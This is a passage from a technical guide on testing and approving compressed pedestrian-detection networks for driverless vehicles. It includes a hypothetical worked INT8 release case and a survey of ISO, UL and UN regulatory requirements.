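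There is little direct evidence that this helps under shift. In the closest experiment, Jiang and colleagues changed the step size of one layer at a time in a 4-bit network. Making the steps for one early layer's weights 20% larger lowered accuracy by 0.03 points on clip art and 0.54 on infographics. For a later layer, the losses were 0.39 and 0.43, so the early layer mattered less on clip art and slightly more on infographics. These differences are too small to support firm conclusions, but they illustrate why a developer shouldn't choose the layers using clean images or a single kind of corruption. Calibration with degraded images has the same limitation.

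### Shifts that nobody modelled

Liebenwein and colleagues suspect that their repaired networks would again lose more accuracy than the originals under a corruption unlike any in training, but their experiment couldn't test this. Developers can partly test it by leaving a whole group of corruptions out of training. For example, they can retrain the compressed model without any kind of noise and test it on noise, then do the same for blur, weather and digital effects. If they also retrain the original model on the same images each time, they can compare the two to see how much accuracy compression loses under corruptions that neither model has seen.

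If the gap is small on groups left out of training, the repair probably helps beyond its own examples. If the gap closes only for groups included in training, the repair covers only those conditions, and compressing less is safer. After testing, the developer can train the final model on all the groups. The test is still somewhat optimistic, because developers can leave out only groups they have thought of.

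## Deciding whether the compressed model may be released

Developers should write down the limits a compressed model must meet before they see its test results. Afterwards, it is too easy to excuse a bad figure by saying that the fog was unusually thick or that the vehicle rarely drives at night. Some of these reasons may be good, but developers could have considered them when they set the limits.

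### Setting the limits

Each combination of a test condition and a safety-relevant class needs a minimum acceptable score and a maximum acceptable drop from the original model's score.

A maximum loss alone would pass a compressed model that is as bad as a bad original. A floor alone could pass one that scores well below a good original. This matters because the company has usually driven, simulated and reviewed the original far more than the compressed model. If the compressed model loses only a point or two, most of that evidence probably still applies. If it loses ten points in daylight and still clears the floor, the company knows much less about the detector it would be releasing.

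The floor should come from what the vehicle has to do. A car at speed *v* that takes time *t* to confirm a pedestrian and then brakes at rate *a* needs a distance of

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 60 km/h on a wet road, taking half a second to confirm the pedestrian and braking at 4 m/s², needs 8 + 35 = 43 m to stop. The compressed model for such a car therefore needs a separate minimum detection score for pedestrians beyond 30 m.

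It is harder to say how often the detector must succeed. That depends on how many of its misses the other sensors make up for and how many collisions are acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800, the international guidance on AI in road vehicles, for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. The minimum success rate is therefore partly a judgement, and developers should record their reasoning.

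The model has to meet every limit separately, since better detection in rain doesn't help a pedestrian on a dark road.

A result should pass only if its whole 95% confidence interval is below the limit on loss. It fails if the whole interval is above the limit, and is undecided if the interval includes the limit. Requiring every result to pass makes a wrong approval unlikely, because a model whose true loss is above the limit in one condition will pass in that condition at most about 2.5% of the time, however many other conditions there are.

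Good models often fail this test when it uses too few cases. Suppose the limit is a loss of 2 points, the true loss is 1 point in each of four conditions, and the original and compressed models differ in 4% of cases. With 2,000 cases per condition, the compressed model passes all four only about one time in seven. With 8,000, it passes about 98% of the time. A team that keeps rejecting models it believes are good should collect more cases before it loosens the limit.

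### A worked case: an 8-bit pedestrian detector

A hypothetical company runs driverless taxis at up to 60 km/h, day and night, in rain and fog. Its new camera detector is too slow in FP16, so the team builds an INT8 version. For each condition and distance, the team has recordings of 2,000 encounters, each with a different pedestrian on a different drive. A pedestrian counts as found if the tracking software confirms the detection within half a second.

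The team has set these limits:

- At least 95% found within 30 m, and at least 85% from 30 to 60 m.
- A loss of at most 2 percentage points against the original, in every row.
- A fixed maximum number of false alarms per hour.

These floors would be far too low for a car that relied on one half-second of camera images. They were set on the assumption that the detector gets further chances as the car approaches and that the car has other sensors. Both versions meet the false-alarm limit. The other results are below, with 95% intervals in brackets. The intervals for the loss come from paired comparisons.

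| Condition and distance | Original | INT8 | Loss in points | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear day, to 30 m | 98.8% | 98.6% (98.0 to 99.0) | 0.2 (−0.2 to 0.6) | Pass |
| Clear day, 30–60 m | 94.0% | 93.4% (92.2 to 94.4) | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) | Pass |
| Rain, to 30 m | 97.8% | 97.4% (96.6 to 98.0) | 0.4 (−0.2 to 1.0) | Pass |
| Rain, 30–60 m | 91.0% | 90.3% (88.9 to 91.5) | 0.7 (−0.1 to 1.5) | Pass |
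| Fog, to 30 m | 97.2% | 96.7% (95.8 to 97.4) | 0.5 (−0.1 to 1.1) | Pass |
| Fog, 30–60 m | 89.0% | 88.1% (86.6 to 89.4) | 0.9 (0.0 to 1.8) | Pass |
| Night, to 30 m | 97.5% | 96.9% (96.0 to 97.6) | 0.6 (0.0 to 1.2) | Pass |
| Night, 30–60 m | 88.5% | 82.0% (80.3 to 83.6) | 6.5 (5.1 to 7.9) | Fail |

The compressed detector fails both limits in the last row, and its intervals are far from the limits, so more data wouldn't change the result. The original detector passes in that row, so compression caused the failure. The average loss over all eight rows is only 1.3 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.6, so a team that applied its 2-point limit to the average would have released this detector.

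The team now has four choices:

| Choice | What must be tested again | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair the model | Every row, with fresh night recordings | The repair may do harm elsewhere |
| Exclude or restrict night driving | Dusk, tunnels and the switch to the restricted mode | The car has to know when it is dark |
| Rely on lidar at night | The combined output at night, and driving with a faulty lidar | Both sensors may miss the same people |
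| Withhold release | Nothing until there is a new build | The model now in the cars may be worse |

The team could exclude night from the car's *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which it may drive itself. But darkness also occurs in tunnels and underground car parks, and a trip that starts in daylight may end after sunset. The team would have to test whether the car recognises these situations early enough and what it then does with a passenger on board. By the 3/*n* bound, that takes hundreds of dusk drives even if none fails.

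A speed limit is a milder restriction. At 40 km/h, the car from the earlier calculation stops within 21 m on a wet road, so it no longer depends on detecting pedestrians beyond 30 m. But the 96.9% figure covers everyone within 30 m, and the detector may do much worse at 25 m than at 10 m. The team should split that row into shorter distance ranges before relying on it. The team also needs to run whole-system driving tests at the new speed, since a taxi driving at 40 km/h on a 60 km/h road may create new hazards.

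If the team relies on lidar to find the pedestrians that the INT8 camera detector misses, it has to use synchronised recordings to count the pedestrians that both detectors miss. Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if the misses are unrelated, and a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van is hard for both. Suppose that at night, between 30 and 60 m, the camera detector misses 360 of 2,000 pedestrians (18%) and the lidar detector misses 10%. Multiplying the rates gives 1.8%. But if the lidar finds only 60% of the 360 people whom the camera missed, the two together miss 144, or 7.2%. The team also needs a rule for what the car does at night when the lidar fails, which probably brings back the speed limit.

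Withholding release is the safe choice for a new vehicle. But if the taxis already drive at night with an older detector, the team should run that detector on the same recordings. If it finds only 78% of distant pedestrians, keeping it is no safer than releasing the update, and the night restriction should apply to it too.

**Repairing the model.** The team builds one version with only the weights quantized and another with only the activations quantized. Nearly all of the loss comes from quantizing the activations. All 500 calibration images came from daytime drives, so the team replaces half of them with night images from drives that are not in the test set.

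That makes a new engine with new ranges in every layer, so the daytime results no longer apply. The night test also needs new recordings, because the team used the old ones to find the fault. On 2,000 new night encounters at 30 to 60 m, the original detector finds 88.3% and the repaired one 87.6% (86.1 to 89.0), a loss of 0.7 points (−0.2 to 1.6). The repaired detector now passes at night, but its loss in rain at 30 to 60 m has risen from 0.7 to 1.3 points (0.4 to 2.2). Perhaps bright headlights in the night images widened some of the ranges. The other rows still pass.

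The rain result is undecided because the interval includes the limit of 2. The team's plan allows one larger repeat, and uses the wider 97.5% intervals for both attempts because a second attempt gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. On 6,000 fresh encounters in rain, the loss is 0.9 points, with a 97.5% interval from 0.3 to 1.5, so the detector passes. The other rows also pass with the wider intervals. The team then resets the confidence thresholds, repeats the visibility warning tests and the whole-system driving tests, and releases the detector for day and night. If the repeat had failed, the team would have had to return to the build and could not have tried a third set of recordings.

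### What the standards ask for

No international standard supplies the numbers in this example. The older standards divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a damaged weight file, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but don't perform well enough for the situation. The failure at night belongs under ISO 21448 because no part of the detector was broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes ISO 21448 as applying where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings from sensors and processing algorithms, but that description doesn't mention compression.

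ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. According to its introduction, applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. It focuses instead on an *assurance argument*, written for each project, that the AI parts of the vehicle are safe enough, with supporting evidence. It has clauses on metrics and thresholds, the role of quantitative targets, and collecting data from vehicles in use. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what ISO/PAS 8800 recommends as the basis for safety requirements, including weaknesses found in operation and a definition of the input space, which for a camera network would cover conditions such as darkness and fog.

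This document also comes closest to dealing with compression. Its August 2024 draft has an annex section on the "target execution environment", meaning the hardware and software that will run the model. The section's headings cover the optimization of parameters and architecture, distillation, and an "analysis for differences". Pruning and quantization fit under optimization, and a paired comparison with the original model is one way to analyse differences. But the annex is informative, which in ISO's usage means that it gives guidance and sets no requirements.

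UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. It doesn't set pass marks for performance either. In a safety case, test results for the original network support the compressed one only if the company can show that they carry over, using evidence such as the paired comparisons above.

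### The UN rules and compression

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving, in two texts. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do so, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group of countries that includes the United States, and each country decides how much of it to write into national law.

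According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the draft global regulation covered general driving requirements, safe interaction with the user, a safety management system at the manufacturer, requirements for the manufacturer's testing, a safety case, and monitoring after release. NHTSA's list includes no detection rates. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the standard as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers therefore have to work out for themselves what that standard means for detecting a pedestrian 45 m away in the dark, and defend their answer to an approval authority.

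None of these summaries mentions compression. Whether a compressed network counts as a changed product depends on the rules for updates, which are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarizes regulatory documents, describes UN guidance from 2023 under which AI software updates must not "significantly modify" certified functions unless certification resumes. The word "significantly" is open to interpretation for the INT8 detector, which changed detection by 0.2 points on a clear day at close range and by 6.5 points at night farther away.

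A newer UN reference document on AI in vehicles is firmer, but it is still a draft, due for submission in June 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, retraining creates a new system version, which the manufacturer must verify, validate and have assessed again before releasing it under the UN rules on software updates. This covers pruning followed by retraining, quantization-aware training and distillation. Read literally, it doesn't cover post-training quantization, which involves no retraining but can do as much damage. I expect an approval authority to treat that as a software change anyway, but it would be better if the final text said so.

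Governments don't agree on how strict release rules should be. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that regulators check how a manufacturer manages its AI, including its data, testing and change control. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, one advantage the proposal gave was that model updates wouldn't each need a new approval. A company could then fix a night failure quickly, but this relies on the company setting good release limits. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that "system updates and thresholds" was on a list of open items for the UN rules in May 2026, and final drafts of the next amendments aren't due until January 2029.

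The European Union's approval rules, on EUR-Lex, set criteria for assessing a manufacturer's validation results, especially simulation results, and specify which data the manufacturer must report from vehicles in use. China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026 that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance, which a person has to supervise, and has sections on software identification and on modifying an approved vehicle type. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until July 2027.

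### Which updates need new tests

A company doesn't have to wait for regulators to define a significant change. Rerunning the recorded test set takes computer time but no new labels, so the team can do it for every build. Track and road tests cost much more, so it helps to know what an update can affect before repeating them.

| Change | What it can alter | What to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New calibration set | Activation ranges, and with some methods the rounded weights | All recorded tests, thresholds and warnings |
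| New prune ratio or any retraining | The weights | All of these, plus whole-system driving tests |
| New compiler version | How the chip carries out each layer, and at what precision | Output comparison and timing, then more if outputs differ |
| New chip | The same, plus heat and delay | The same, plus driving tests with the new delay |
| New camera or image processing | Every input | All tests, on new or reprocessed recordings |
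| New confidence threshold | Which detections count | Detection rates and false alarms, from stored outputs |

The team can safely skip tests only after a compiler update. If the new engine's outputs match the old one's bit for bit on every test image, every score computed from them is the same, and only the timing needs a new test. The team should first run the old engine twice, because some chips add numbers in a varying order and don't reproduce their own outputs exactly. If the engines differ, the tests are still needed even when the average difference is small, because many answers can still have changed.

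A change of camera is easy to overlook because the network file stays the same, but the old recordings no longer match what the vehicle's camera produces. If only the processing software changed, the company can run the new version on any raw frames it kept. If the lens or sensor changed, it has to record new drives.

Testing successive builds on the same recordings can also leak test information into development, because builds are selected for their scores on those recordings. Reserving some recordings for final candidates only, and replacing part of that reserve each year, helps reduce this leakage.

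### Learning from vehicles in use

Both ISO/PAS 8800 and the UN rules call for monitoring after release. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes the assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800 as continuing through the system's whole life cycle, so work on the argument for the INT8 detector continues after the taxis receive the detector.

Crashes are too rare to be the only signal. The European Commission has tested indicators that might give earlier warning on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUROC of 0.832. But if the car calculates these indicators from its own detections, it can calculate neither for a pedestrian that the compressed detector missed, so the log of a near miss can look like an uneventful drive.

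The team needs a second source of information to find such cases. It can search for pedestrians whom the lidar detected but the camera network missed, pedestrians whom the network first detected at 15 m on an open road, and sudden braking. It can also upload a random sample of recordings, run the original model on them in a data centre, and have people label the frames where the two models' outputs differ, along with some where they match.

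The random sample also shows whether the release test was realistic. The repaired detector missed 12.4% of distant pedestrians in the night test. Suppose people label 400 such encounters picked at random from the first month of night driving and find that the detector missed 70 of them. At the test's rate it would have missed about 50, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the lenses get dirty in service, or the taxis visit darker streets than the test drives did. The new rate, 17.5%, exceeds the 15% that the floor allows, so the company should impose the night speed limit while it looks for the cause.

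New failures should go into both the training data and the test set, with no drive appearing in both. But a test set made only of recorded failures is misleading, because the current model scores zero on it by construction and almost any new build will do better, if only because some of the misses were borderline. When a taxi fails to detect a cyclist in low sun, the team should collect other drives in low sun, including ones where nothing went wrong, and compare the current model and the new build on those. The team should also add a row for low sun to the release table, and set its floor and maximum loss before testing the next build.
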